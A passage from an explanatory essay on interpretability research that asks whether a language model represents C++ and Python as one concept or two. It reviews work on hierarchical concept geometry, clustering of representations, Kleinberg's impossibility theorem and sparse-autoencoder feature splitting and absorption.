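The parent is perpendicular to the difference between child and parent, as in the theorem, even though the categories are meaningless. "Blegg" is also perpendicular to the difference between "lant" and "nant", because its dot product with each is 1/3. Any other consistent hierarchy over the six tokens would give the same result.

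(Golechha and colleagues write "blegg" as the sum a + b + c. With the sum, the last line would come to 1 − 3 = −2. The rule that Park and colleagues use for a vector's length gives the average instead, so the example survives.)

Gemma has far more tokens than dimensions, so whitening cannot make all of its token vectors perpendicular. But random vectors in 2,048 dimensions are nearly perpendicular anyway, with a typical cosine of about 1/√2048, or 0.02, so the made-up hierarchy should still approximately pass. The abstract of *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* describes the original results as "trivially true in high-dimensional spaces".

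Golechha and colleagues make the same objection to another result, in which Park and colleagues represent a group of sibling categories as a shape with one corner per category, such as a triangle for mammals, birds and fish. Almost any three points form a triangle, and among a few random points in 2,048 dimensions, one will almost never fall inside the shape formed by the others.

The result for emotions seems to me the least damaging. Golechha and colleagues expected joy and sadness to point in opposite directions, but found them roughly perpendicular. However, the theory requires words that are not sad, including joyful ones, to have a dot product of zero with the sadness vector. The difference *joy − sadness* would represent the opposition between the two, and it can still push the model toward either emotion.

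### What the controls rule out

High dimensionality alone cannot explain the right angles. If a child and its parent were unrelated vectors of equal length, they would be nearly perpendicular, but the difference vector (child minus parent) would not be perpendicular to the parent. Its cosine with the parent would be about −0.71. When Park and colleagues replaced each category's parent with a random category, the cosines similarly moved far from zero.

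The nonsense hierarchy works because the child's words are also the parent's words. "Lant" contributes a third of "blegg", just enough to produce the right angle. Park and colleagues found the same effect when they shuffled the vectors among the tokens but kept the word lists. The cosines stayed near zero, and they derive this in their appendix from the shared words, much as in the six-token example.

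They then drew 70% of each category's words independently, so the sample for "mammal" was no longer a subset of the sample for "animal". The cosines stayed near zero for the real vectors but not for the shuffled ones.

A rough calculation shows why. Suppose a parent has N words, its child has half of them, and the word vectors are all perpendicular with length 1. With the full lists, parent · child and parent · parent are both 1/N, so they cancel. With the 70% samples, parent · child is still 1/N on average, but parent · parent rises to 1/(0.7N), or about 1.43/N, so they no longer cancel and the cosine is about −0.24. That is close to the −0.2 that Park and colleagues mention for this control, and about ten times the size of a typical cosine between random vectors.

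The real vectors pass because words for mammals resemble one another, so one sample of them is much like another. A list that mixes words like "toaster" and "penguin" should fail because its words have much less in common. The vectors of an untrained model should also fail.

Park and colleagues reported a test on 957 categories in a workshop paper in the summer of 2024. The first version of the critique, *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, followed in September, before the finished paper appeared at the ICLR conference in 2025. The finished paper includes the independent samples, and Park pointed to them in his reply to the critics. The six-token example depends on shared words, so it does not explain the result from those samples.

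Golechha and colleagues showed that a plot showing right angles is weak evidence for a taxonomy, particularly if it uses the same words used to build the vectors. But the tests on split samples and held-out words show that the WordNet categories match some structure in the model's representations.

The sibling control is probably the most relevant one for C++ and Python. Sibling categories such as "mammal" and "bird" share few words or none, so shared words cannot make their vectors alike. The cosine similarity between their real vectors was still substantial, and it fell to almost zero after shuffling. If C++ and Python are siblings under "programming language", we should expect their vectors to be more alike than those of two random categories.

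### Why co-occurrence is enough

The split-sample control shows that the geometry depends on meaning in some way, but not how the geometry arises in the model. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, propose that it arises because words that are close together in WordNet tend to appear near each other in text. For example, "tree" appears near "plant" more often than near "organism".

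They measured this in English Wikipedia, counting two words as occurring together if they were within 16 words of each other. They compared each count with what chance would produce given how common the two words are. The excess over chance fell roughly exponentially with the number of steps between the words in the hierarchy:

association ≈ 1.967 × e^(−1.235 × steps)

Take four words, with "flower" and "tree" under "plant" and "bird" and "fish" under "animal". Siblings are two steps apart, and words from different branches are four steps apart. The formula then gives these associations:

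| | flower | tree | bird | fish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **flower** | 1.967 | 0.166 | 0.014 | 0.014 |
| **tree** | 0.166 | 1.967 | 0.014 | 0.014 |
| **bird** | 0.014 | 0.014 | 1.967 | 0.166 |
| **fish** | 0.014 | 0.014 | 0.166 | 1.967 |

Word2vec, an older method, gives each word one vector, and the dot products of these vectors approximate such a table. In effect, it breaks the table down into patterns (its eigenvectors) and keeps the strongest ones. One pattern gives plants +1 and animals −1. Its strength, or eigenvalue, is 1.967 + 0.166 − 0.014 − 0.014 = 2.105. Another gives "flower" +1, "tree" −1 and the animals 0, and its strength is 1.967 − 0.166 = 1.801.

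The split between plants and animals is stronger than the split between "flower" and "tree" because it keeps those two words on the same side, so their association adds to its total instead of reducing it. Nava and Wyart proved that the main splits come in this order, from coarse to fine, in any tree of categories where every category has the same number of children and association falls with distance. The method produces this order without a hierarchy being built into it.

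They tested the prediction on small trees sampled from WordNet, each with 15 words and two children per category. They drew up to 5,000 trees from each of the 21 starting words that had enough descendants. For each tree, they compared the strongest patterns in the vectors with those the formula predicts. The match was clearly better than after shuffling, both for word2vec and for Gemma's unembedding vectors. It was also better than after shuffling only the words within a tree, so the match depends on each word's position as well as on which words are in the tree. With seven-word trees, 144 starting words had enough descendants, and the prediction held for most of those too.

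Nava and Wyart reran Park and colleagues' 70% test on artificial vectors built from the formula alone, without a language model. The differences between child and parent were again close to perpendicular to the parent, though with more scatter than in Gemma. Passing the test therefore does not show that a model has any special mechanism for hierarchies.

Nava and Wyart conclude that this organization may be useful to a model but does not arise because it is useful. The evidence supports a slightly weaker claim, that co-occurrence is enough to produce the geometry in word2vec and that the same geometry appears in Gemma. Their theory does not cover how a transformer such as Gemma learns. Knowing how a pattern arose also does not establish whether the model uses it.

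A positive result for code from a test on names is weak evidence that the model treats programs in different languages similarly. The names "C++" and "Python", for example, often appear together in job advertisements, course lists and forum posts, which might make their vectors similar even if the model treated programs in the two languages very differently.

### Inner layers and longer names

Park and colleagues could study only categories made of single tokens, whereas a program has many tokens. They could also study only the last layer, because their whitening relies on the unembedding vectors, but much of a model's processing happens in earlier layers. Nava and Wyart tried the middle layers of Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 1B and found a match with WordNet that was above chance but much weaker.

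*Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2026) develops a method for the inner layers. It uses two Llama models, two models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family, and hierarchies from five domains: locations, research topics, people, organizations and organisms. Many of the names in these hierarchies have several tokens, such as "Babe Ruth" under "baseball player".

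To complete the prompt "Osaka is part of", a model has to get from its representation of "Osaka" to "Japan". The researchers approximated this step with a separate linear map for each domain and each level of the hierarchy. Running the map backwards from "Japan" gives a direction for things that are part of Japan. To classify a new city, they chose the country whose direction had the largest dot product with the city's representation.

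They kept only relations that the model got right in a multiple-choice question. They also tested the map on branches left out of its training. For locations, they trained it on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested it on Asia and Africa.

*Accuracy* in the table is the share of items that the method put under the correct parent. *Causality* is the share of edits that succeeded. For example, the researchers subtract the direction for France from the representation of "Paris" and add the direction for Germany, and the edit succeeds if "Germany" becomes more probable than "France". The results are for Llama 3.1 8B. The SVM is an ordinary linear classifier, which had the advantage of training on some of the test data.

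| Domain | Accuracy | Accuracy of the SVM | Causality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Research topics | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| People | 0.89 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| Organizations | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| Organisms | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.57 |

On the items that all four models answered correctly, accuracy ranged from 0.53 to 0.98 and causality from 0.12 to 0.75. The gap between the two was wide for organisms in Qwen3 14B, the largest of the models, where the method found the right parent 80% of the time but only 12% of the edits worked. So a taxonomy can be easy to read from a model's representations along directions that have little effect on the model's answers.

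The hierarchical information was concentrated in about 150 to 250 of several thousand dimensions, and these dimensions were largely different for each domain. When Sakata and colleagues trained the maps on one domain and tested them on another, accuracy often stayed fairly high, but causality dropped sharply and was close to zero for some pairs of domains. The hierarchies still had similar overall shapes. On a measure that compares the shapes of two sets of points, the average distance between two hierarchical domains was 1.88, compared with 4.87 between a hierarchical domain and nouns from ordinary text.

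The five domains did not include programming languages. Given how poorly the edits carried over, we probably can't learn much about C++ and Python from a direction that works for animals or cities. A test of a taxonomy of programming languages should train on programming languages, perhaps holding out one branch for testing.

Some of the mistakes also show that the method can contradict itself across levels of the taxonomy. It correctly put "dolphin" under "Cetacea", but at the next level up it chose "fish" instead of "mammal", even though all cetaceans are mammals. This can happen because each level has its own map, and nothing in the method forces the levels to agree. For the Chinese city of Leping, the method got the lower level wrong (India) and the higher level right (Eastern Asia).

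Since the researchers had filtered out relations that the model got wrong, the dolphin error probably comes from the linear map rather than a gap in the model's knowledge. Dolphins also share many associations with fish in ordinary text, such as the sea, fins and fishing nets. A readout trained to recover one taxonomy may pick up a different grouping when the two conflict. For a chain such as Python to programming language to formal language, we should therefore check each link separately and then check that the answers are consistent.

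### Neurons shared by broad and narrow categories

The evidence so far is about directions, but another approach looks at individual neurons, the separate units within a model's layers. In *Analyze the Neurons, not the Embeddings*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2025) used a method since named ExpertLens to find the neurons that respond to a given concept. They avoided WordNet because they considered its hierarchy unintuitive, and wrote ten small hierarchies by hand instead. Under "animal", for example, they put "dog", "cat", "horse" and "cheetah".

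For each concept, the researchers collected 400 sentences about it and 1,000 about other things, all written by a language model. They measured how well each neuron's activity picked out the sentences about the concept, using the area under the precision–recall curve. A neuron that scored above 0.5 counted as an *expert* for that concept.

They then measured what share of the neurons that were experts for all four narrow concepts were also experts for the broad one. In Pythia 12B, an open model from the research group EleutherAI, the share was 42% for "animal" and ranged from 32% for "occupation" to 76% for "sport" across the ten hierarchies. It was below 10% when the researchers paired a broad concept with randomly chosen narrow ones, and below 15% when they paired it with the four members of a random category, such as "animal" with four kinds of clothing.

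Narrow categories share neurons with the broad category above them far more often than expected by chance. But most of the neurons that the concepts "dog", "cat", "horse" and "cheetah" shared were not experts for "animal". They may respond to something like fur or four legs, or to a category between the two levels. Fedzechkina and colleagues also found that two narrow concepts, such as "motorcycle" and "bicycle", often shared more neurons with each other than either did with the broad concept "vehicle".

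The sentences may account for some of the overlap, since a passage about dogs is quite likely to mention animals. The researchers did not activate the shared neurons to see what the model would write. For code, it would be easy to run the same comparison on programs without comments, using C++, Python, Java and Rust as the narrow concepts and source code as the broad one.

### What a taxonomy can settle

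A taxonomy that lists C++ and Python under "programming language" is consistent with counting them as one concept or two, because it doesn't specify which level to use.

The model's representations don't determine which boundary to use either, even when they fit the taxonomy well. In the invented example above, C++ was (3, 2, 0) and Python was (3, 0, 2). The filter for source code can use the 3 that they share, and the tool that picks a compiler can use the difference between them.

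Counting steps in the tree won't help set a boundary, because the number of steps depends on how much detail the taxonomist included. C++ and Python are two steps apart if both come directly under "programming language", but four if someone adds "systems languages" above C++ and "scripting languages" above Python, even though the model hasn't changed.

It can also be hard to tell which taxonomy a model fits. One tree might group programming languages by how they run and another by what people use them for. If the geometry largely follows co-occurrence, both trees could do better than a shuffled one, because languages that are close in either tree probably appear in the same texts. A researcher who tests only one tree may take its success as evidence for that particular grouping. It would be better to test both on the same programs and see which predicts the similarities more closely.

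A taxonomy is more useful for deciding what to compare. Suppose we measure the distance between C++ and Python programs at some layer. That distance is hard to interpret until we also know the distances between Python 2 and Python 3, between C++ and HTML, and between C++ and a recipe. If C++ and Python are about as far apart as the two versions of Python, the layer gives little support for treating them as two concepts. There is little support for treating them as one if they are nearly as far apart as C++ and a recipe. Any distance in between is compatible with the taxonomy, and whoever stated the purpose has to choose which level to use.

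## Taking a boundary from the model's own clusters and features

Researchers can also take a boundary from the model itself by having an algorithm group the model's representations and then looking at what the members of each group have in common. This can reveal groups that researchers would not have thought to look for, such as the separate clusters for percentages and sums of money in BERT. But someone still has to choose the number of groups, and that choice can determine whether C++ and Python end up in the same one.

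### From words in context to labelled clusters

Dalvi and colleagues, who found the BERT clusters, used a method that researchers call *latent concept discovery*. It has three steps:

1. Run the model on a large body of text and save the representation of each word in its sentence.
2. Group the saved representations with a clustering algorithm.
3. Label each cluster by looking at its words and the sentences they came from.

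Because a word's representation depends on its context, the same word can belong to several clusters. In *Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models* (2024), for example, different uses of "trump" fall into different clusters. In code, the symbol `<` can compare two numbers, enclose a type (as in `vector<int>` in C++) or open a block of PHP. In *Analyzing Latent Concepts in Code Language Models*, Sharma, Pungliya and colleagues (2025) could tell these uses apart by checking which cluster a particular `<` belonged to.

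For the second step, Dalvi and colleagues used *agglomerative clustering*. The algorithm starts with every point in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two clusters whose merger least increases the spread of points around their cluster averages. The mergers form a tree. The algorithm needs the distance between every pair of points, which takes about 400 GB of memory for 200,000 words.

The *k-means* algorithm takes less computation and doesn't build a tree. The researcher chooses a number K, and the algorithm places K centres among the points. It assigns each point to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats these two steps until the centres stop moving.

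Hawasly, Dalvi and Durrani (2024), in *Scaling up Discovery of Latent Concepts in Deep NLP Models*, compared the two algorithms on the same data. They trained BERT further on three tagging tasks so that its last layer should contain known categories. They then made 600 clusters and counted a cluster as matching a tag if at least 95% of its words had that tag.

| Tags | Clusters that match a tag: agglomerative | k-means | Tags that some cluster matches: agglomerative | k-means |
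|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 47.8% | 60.2% | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| Detailed grammatical categories | 67.2% | 70.5% | 22.6% | 23.6% |
| Semantic tags | 46.8% | 58.8% | 50.7% | 59.7% |

K-means did at least as well on every measure, and using it has let most later studies work with more data. But the table shows that two reasonable algorithms can divide the same points quite differently. K-means tends to produce round, medium-sized clusters, so it might split the C++ programs into two clusters if they formed a long, thin band.

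### What the clusters contain

Most of BERT's clusters made sense to people but did not match a standard category. Annotators found a meaning for 243 of the 279 clusters they examined (87%). When Dalvi and colleagues compared all 1,000 clusters with existing tags, using a threshold of 90%, only 30% matched a part of speech and 4% matched a WordNet category. Another 23% matched a capitalization pattern.

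The remaining clusters were often narrower than any tag, or mixed several properties. One contained places in Germany, another years from the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, and a third superlatives ending in "-est". One cluster put "Moms" and "Granny" together with "housekeeper" and "Nanny", although the sentences did not say whether the housekeepers were women. Linguists would not propose this category, but it is useful to know about if the model will make decisions about people.

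The annotators could not find a relation in the other 36 clusters. BERT may group those words by something people don't recognize, or the clusters may just hold words that didn't fit elsewhere. The 87% figure is also hard to interpret on its own, because people who look for a relation among a few dozen words will sometimes find one by chance. Including random groups of words among the clusters would show how often that happens.

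Sharma and colleagues applied the method to code. They took 30,000 programs from a public collection, computed representations with CodeBERT (a version of BERT for code) and two other models, and grouped the representations into 350 clusters with k-means. In the last layer of CodeBERT, 328 of the 350 clusters matched a syntactic category at the 90% threshold.

That is a far higher share than in BERT, but the categories were probably much broader. The 328 clusters matched only 36 categories, an average of nine clusters per category. A single category such as "identifier" covers nearly every name a programmer makes up. The other 22 clusters matched no category at this threshold. Sharma and colleagues describe some clusters as blends of, for example, control flow, error handling and the use of variable names.

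Some clusters crossed language boundaries. One contained the keywords that begin a function, including `function` from JavaScript and `def` from Python. By contrast, another contained Python's data structures and their methods. So the same clustering can group some tokens by role across languages and others by language. The clusters contain individual tokens, though, and a whole C++ program has tokens in many of them.

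Sharma and colleagues removed very frequent tokens, such as `int`, `{` and `;`, because they tended to form huge, uninformative clusters. This makes sense for studying the roles of tokens, but for our question it discards some of the most obvious differences between C++ and Python, since all three tokens are more common in C++.

They also tested whether the clusters stayed the same after edits that don't change a program's behaviour. Renaming variables left an average overlap of about 67% between the old and new clusters, measured as the number of tokens in both versions divided by the number in either. Reordering statements reduced the overlap to as little as 53%. They consider the clusters robust, but a one-third difference is large when only the names have changed. Some of that difference may come from k-means, which can give different clusters each time it runs.

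### How closely clusters match human categories

The largest comparison with human judgement used categories from classic psychology experiments, including Rosch's. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) collected 1,049 items in 34 categories, such as furniture and birds, along with people's ratings of how typical each item was of its category. They clustered the items' representations in more than 40 models and compared the clusters with the human categories.

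They scored the agreement on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 means the two groupings are identical. All the models beat chance, averaging about 0.55 at each model's best layer. BERT-large, with 340 million parameters, reached 0.60 and equalled or beat models a hundred times its size. Word2vec scored about as well as many modern models, which fits the evidence from WordNet that co-occurrence alone can produce much of this structure.

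The models did worse on typicality. People consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin, so Shani and colleagues checked whether the vector for "robin" was closer than the vector for "penguin" to the vector for "bird". The correlation with human ratings was 0.38 for BERT and below 0.15 for most text-generating models. The layers that gave the best clusters generally had even weaker correlations. But a category's prototype is more like the average of its members than like its name, so measuring the distance to that average might give a different result.

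Shani and colleagues also concluded that models compress information more efficiently than people do, but lose nuance. Their measure of efficiency adds the number of bits needed to identify an item's cluster to the average squared distance from each item to the centre of its cluster. They measured those distances in the model's own space, and k-means is designed to minimise them. Human categories were therefore almost bound to score worse, so I don't think the comparison tells us much about how people think.

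A more important limitation of the agreement score for testing boundaries is that the researchers set the number of clusters to the number of human categories. This is a fair test of whether the model's groups resemble ours at our level of detail, but it cannot show whether that level fits the model's representations best.

### The number of clusters

Suppose an agglomerative algorithm groups five kinds of text. It merges Python 2 with Python 3 first, then C with C++, then the two pairs, and adds recipes last. Cutting the tree at different heights gives these clusters:

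| Number of clusters | Clusters |
|---|---|
| 5 | Python 2; Python 3; C; C++; recipes |
| 4 | Python 2 and 3; C; C++; recipes |
| 3 | Python 2 and 3; C and C++; recipes |
| 2 | all programs; recipes |

The representations are the same in every row, but C++ and Python are in one cluster if the researcher asks for two clusters and in different clusters if they ask for three or more.

Researchers usually choose a number of clusters that keeps each one a manageable size. Dalvi and colleagues chose 1,000 because it avoided both clusters with more than 1,000 tokens and large numbers of clusters with fewer than five different words. One rule of thumb, the *elbow method*, is to pick the number beyond which adding clusters barely reduces the spread within them. Dalvi and colleagues found it unreliable, and Sharma and colleagues saw no clear elbow in CodeBERT. Statistical tests can check whether two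 clusters fit the data better than one, but they require assumptions about what a cluster looks like.

The number of clusters also affects how well they seem to match a taxonomy. With one word per cluster, every cluster would match some tag perfectly. Hawasly and colleagues ruled out this extreme by ignoring clusters with five or fewer different words. Broader tags also make matches more likely. When Dalvi and colleagues merged the parts of speech into nine classes, the share of clusters that matched one rose from 30% to 50%. A statement such as "94% of clusters match a syntactic category" therefore means little without the number of clusters and a list of the categories.

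### Kleinberg's theorem

No cleverer algorithm can remove the choice entirely, at least if it has only the distances to work with. In *An Impossibility Theorem for Clustering*, Kleinberg (2002) considered three properties that a clustering method ought to have:

- *Scale invariance:* multiplying all the distances by the same number doesn't change the clusters.
- *Richness:* every possible grouping is the answer for some set of distances.
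- *Consistency:* moving points closer to others in their own cluster, and further from points in other clusters, doesn't change the clusters.

He proved that no method has all three. Three languages are enough to see why. By richness, some distances must make the method put C and C++ together with Python apart, and other distances must make it put all three apart. Suppose these are two such sets:

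| | C to C++ | C to Python | C++ to Python | Clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 2 | 6 | 6 | C and C++; Python |
| Second set | 5 | 5 | 5 | C; C++; Python |

Multiplying the first set by 3 gives 6, 18 and 18. By scale invariance, C and C++ must still be together. But increasing every distance in the second set can also give 6, 18 and 18. In the second set every language is in its own cluster, so by consistency all three must stay apart. The method would have to give two different answers for the same distances. The same argument works for any other numbers, because we can always multiply the first set until every distance in it is larger than the matching distance in the second.

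The usual ways of cutting a tree each violate one of the properties. Fixing the number of clusters violates richness, because the method can never return any other number. Cutting at a fixed distance violates scale invariance, because measuring in different units changes the result. Cutting at a fixed fraction of the largest distance satisfies both of these properties but violates consistency, because moving one cluster further away can merge others.

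Consistency is the easiest of the three properties to give up. Suppose C, C++, Python and Ruby form one cluster, and we move C very close to C++ and Python very close to Ruby. No distance within the cluster has grown, so consistency requires the four to stay together, even though most people would now see two clusters. Clustering can still be useful despite the theorem, but a method's answer depends partly on which properties its designer chose to keep.

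A clustering should be judged by its use, as von Luxburg, Williamson and Guyon argued in *Clustering* (2012). They thought it impossible to evaluate clustering algorithms without knowing why someone wants the clusters and how they will use them. They recommended cataloguing the different kinds of clustering problem instead of looking for one best algorithm. In the example with five kinds of text, the two-cluster version gives an engineer what they need to filter out source code but doesn't help them pick a compiler.

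An engineer who knows the purpose well enough to judge the clusters can often skip clustering and train a classifier. Clustering is more useful earlier, when the engineer doesn't yet know which groups are available.

### Sparse autoencoders and the features that split

A clustering algorithm puts each point in one cluster, but a program can be in Python, sort a list and contain a bug all at once. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) allows for this by describing each representation as a sum:

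representation ≈ constant + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

Each d is a direction from a learned dictionary, and researchers call it an *SAE feature*. Each a is a number that gives the feature's strength in this particular input. A dictionary may have tens of thousands of features, but nearly all the a's are zero for any one input. Training adjusts the features to minimize

squared error + λ × (penalty for active features)

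where λ sets how heavily active features count. The researcher chooses λ and the size of the dictionary in advance. Some SAEs replace the penalty with a fixed limit on how many features can be active.

Features change with the size of the dictionary. In *feature splitting*, several features in a larger dictionary replace one feature from a smaller dictionary. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) recounts an example from Bricken and colleagues (2023), who found a feature that was active on base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits. In a larger dictionary, three features replaced it: one active on the letters in base64 text, one on the digits, and one on base64 that encoded ordinary text.

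The invented vectors from the discussion of taxonomies show why it happens. C++ was (3, 2, 0) and Python was (3, 0, 2), with the 3 representing what they share as source code. Here are three dictionaries that could represent them, leaving out the constant:

| Features in the dictionary | Squared error per program | Active features per program |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 1, 1) | 2 | 1 |
| (3, 2, 0) and (3, 0, 2) | 0 | 1 |
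| (3, 0, 0), (0, 2, 0) and (0, 0, 2) | 0 | 2 |

If the dictionary has only one feature, the best one is the average of C++ and Python, which is active on both and looks like a feature for code. With two features, the code feature splits into one for C++ and one for Python, and the error disappears. The dictionary with three features follows the taxonomy, with one feature for code, one for what is specific to C++ and one for what is specific to Python. It is as accurate as the dictionary with two, but it needs two active features for every program, so training favours the dictionary without a code feature.

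Yet the two languages share the same component in every row. Even if a large dictionary has separate features for C++ and Python and none for code in general, the model may still represent something common to both.

*Feature absorption* has the same cause. Suppose the dictionary has both a general code feature, (3, 0, 0), for C++ and Java, and a complete Python feature, (3, 0, 2). The Python feature is enough to represent a Python program. Activating the code feature as well would increase the penalty and give the wrong sum, (6, 0, 2). So the code feature is active on C++ and Java programs but not on Python ones. An engineer who checked it only on C++ and Java might mistake it for a feature for all source code and build a filter that misses Python programs.

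*Nested dictionaries* try to solve both problems. Bussmann and others proposed one version, Matryoshka SAEs, in 2025. Training requires the first 1,000 features, for example, to reconstruct the representations by themselves, the first 4,000 to do the same, and so on. A code feature among the first 1,000 has to stay active on Python, because the more specific Python feature may not be among them. This gives broad and narrow features in one dictionary, but the researcher still chooses the sizes of the nested parts.

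### Why no dictionary size is the right one

Early work on SAEs raised the hope that a large enough dictionary would contain the model's true features. Leask and colleagues call such a set of features *canonical* if it is unique, complete (nothing is missing) and atomic (no feature divides into simpler ones). We could learn a good deal about C++ and Python from a canonical dictionary by looking up whether each has its own feature. Leask and colleagues tested completeness and atomicity, mainly on eight SAEs for one layer of GPT-2 Small, with 768 to 98,304 features. They also used two SAEs for Gemma 2 2B.

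To test completeness, they invented *stitching*, which moves features from a larger SAE into a smaller one. If adding a feature reduces the smaller SAE's error, the feature carries information that the smaller SAE lacked. If adding it increases the error, the smaller SAE already represented that information, and the reconstruction now includes it twice. In that case, they replaced the overlapping features in the smaller SAE with the new one.

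Trying every combination would take too long, so they classified the features by cosine similarity. For GPT-2, a feature counted as new if its similarity to every feature in the smaller SAE was below 0.7. By this standard, 657 of the 1,536 features in the larger SAE were new compared with the 768-feature SAE. One of them was active on the phrase "make sure", and its nearest counterparts in the smaller SAE had a similarity of about 0.3. The smaller SAE's error was 3.29 on text that activated this feature and 2.70 on other text.

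So the larger SAE had split existing features and also learned some that the smaller one missed. The error also kept falling as the dictionaries grew, from 2.72 with 768 features to 1.21 with 49,152 and 1.14 with 98,304. A researcher could not say at any size in this range that the SAE had found every feature.

Larger dictionaries have a different problem. They can have features for combinations of concepts but none for the concepts themselves. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with coloured shapes. Six features are enough to represent three colours and three shapes, but each coloured shape then activates two of them. A dictionary with nine features can have one for every combination, such as "blue square", and activate only one at a time. The sparsity penalty favours the larger dictionary because fewer of its features are active at once. In the same way, a large dictionary might have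 features for "Python sorting" and "Python file handling" but none for Python in general.

To look for such combinations, they trained a second SAE, called a *meta-SAE*, on the features of the first. It described each of the 49,152 features as a sum of about four simpler ones, drawn from a set of 2,304. The feature for Albert Einstein, for example, broke down into features for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. Given only descriptions of a feature's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right feature from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

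The simpler features also resembled those of an ordinary SAE of similar size, and replacing each one with its nearest match from that SAE made the results only slightly worse. Many features in a large dictionary therefore seem to be combinations of features from a smaller, incomplete dictionary rather than atomic units.

The evidence against completeness seems stronger to me than the evidence against atomicity. The meta-SAE accounted for only 55% of the variance in the features, and some of the parts it found are odd. One part of the feature for the Android operating system, for example, was for Californian cities. Related features may also point in similar directions without the model building one from the others. Einstein's direction could resemble the direction for scientists only because his name appears in texts about science.

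Leask and colleagues conclude that researchers should try several dictionary sizes and pick the one that suits the task. They think SAEs of this kind are unlikely to find canonical features, though they don't rule out that such features exist. They studied two fairly small models and no very large dictionaries, but the penalty that favours "blue square" applies at any size, so a larger dictionary is unlikely to help.

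### Concepts as sets

In later work, Zhang and colleagues treat a concept as a set of inputs and give a way to describe splitting and absorption exactly. They use *formal concept analysis*, a branch of mathematics that studies which objects have which attributes. The objects are inputs, and the attributes are the features each input activates.

We start with some inputs, such as the C++ programs, and list the features that are active on all of them. We then collect every input that activates all the listed features. The result is the smallest set containing the original inputs that the dictionary can pick out by requiring features to be active together. If this set contains no new inputs, the dictionary can pick out the original set exactly, and the set and its list of features form a *formal concept*.

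Consider four inputs (a C++ program, a Java program, a Python program and a recipe) and four possible dictionaries:

| Dictionary | Features, and what activates them | Result starting from C++ | Result starting from C++ and Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | code (all three programs) | all three programs | all three programs |
| Split | one feature for each language | C++ | everything, including the recipe |
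| Absorbed | code (C++ and Java); Python (Python) | C++ and Java | everything, including the recipe |
| Nested | code (all three programs); one feature for each language | C++ | all three programs |

In the small dictionary, C++ and Python are one concept. In the split dictionary they are two, and there is no concept of source code because no feature is active on both. Only the nested dictionary has both the shared concept and the separate ones. The table also shows how splitting differs from absorption, since C++ has its own concept after splitting but shares one with Java in the absorbed dictionary, where Python has its own.

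The results depend on combining features only with "and". If "or" is also allowed, an engineer with the split dictionary can find all source code by accepting anything that activates the C++, Java or Python feature. The missing concept of code is then a set that takes several features to describe.

The formal concepts, ordered from narrow to broad, form a *lattice*. In a lattice, unlike a tree, two groups can overlap without one containing the other. The lattice can therefore include both the memory group {C++, C} and the class group {C++, Python}, with their overlap, {C++}, below them.

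Real dictionaries are much less tidy than the table. Zhang and colleagues examined 36 SAEs for Gemma 2 2B using the first letters of tokens, because every token that begins with "st" also begins with "s". For each prefix, they took the most selective feature that was active on at least 70% of its tokens. Only 5% of the single-letter features closely matched their letter. The feature for "b" was also active on `getBean` and `listBox`, and many features seemed to mean roughly "this letter near the start".

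The features also mostly failed to form a hierarchy. Of the 58,104 pairs in which one prefix contains the other, only 0.8% had a narrower feature whose inputs were a proper subset of the broader feature's inputs. In 39% of pairs the two prefixes had the same feature, and in 29% neither set of inputs contained the other. Some categories based on meaning also failed to nest. Weekdays, for example, had their own features, but these often lay outside the feature for time.

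Absorption also differed from the simple account. In one SAE, the feature for "s" missed 682 tokens that begin with that letter, and 306 of them activated a feature for the fragment "st". But that feature was also active on "estanding", which doesn't begin with "s". Nearly all the absorbing features overlapped the broader feature in this way, rather than being narrower versions of it. So if a code feature is inactive on Python, the feature active in its place may not be specific to Python and could be active on any indented text, including recipes.

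As the number of features that can be active at once increased, the chance that an active narrower feature was accompanied by the broader one rose from 0.41 to 0.91 and then to 0.99. Whether a dictionary shows Python as a kind of code may therefore depend on this setting as well as on the dictionary's size.

Zhang and colleagues also looked for a hierarchy without using labels. For each feature, they found the most selective other feature that was active on at least 70% of the same tokens. When this second feature was fairly specific, it represented a broader category in 70% of cases, such as news media for Reuters and CNN. For 87% of features, though, the second feature was too broad to meet that condition. They also caution that a hierarchy can appear by accident. In their artificial data, one appeared among categories that had no hierarchy, because of how the points were arranged.

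### Using the model's groups to propose a boundary

Clusters and features can suggest other comparisons to someone testing C++ against Python, which is their main advantage over a taxonomy. A taxonomy of programming languages wouldn't suggest grouping `def` with `function` or comparing code with mathematics, and it wouldn't reveal that a supposed code feature doesn't activate on Python. *The Geometry of Concepts* (Li, Michaud and colleagues, 2025) grouped about 16,000 SAE features from Gemma 2 2B by which ones tended to be active in the same stretches of text. When it divided them into two groups, one was for code and mathematics and the other for ordinary English.

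With three groups instead of two, the English group mainly split into one group for short messages and dialogue and another for long scientific papers. Code and mathematics stayed together, and their shared group appeared with all five measures of co-activity tested. Someone looking for a concept of source code alone would therefore have needed more than three groups.

Trying a range of settings is therefore better than reporting one. If C++ and Python share a cluster when there are fewer than 40 clusters and separate when there are more, the researcher should report that range. A boundary that appears in only one dictionary, or at only one value of K, is a poor candidate. When several boundaries persist over wide ranges, the researcher has to choose between them based on their purpose, as they would when choosing a level of a taxonomy.

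The researcher also needs to test the boundary on programs that weren't used to find it. K-means with K set to 2 will divide even a single round cloud of points into two clearly different halves, so measuring the difference on those same points would confirm almost any boundary.

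## Choosing the examples, the layer and the distance measure

To test a candidate boundary, a researcher has to collect C++ and Python programs, turn each program into a point and measure how far apart the points are. A poor choice at any of these steps can create a gap between the languages or hide one.

### What else differs between the examples

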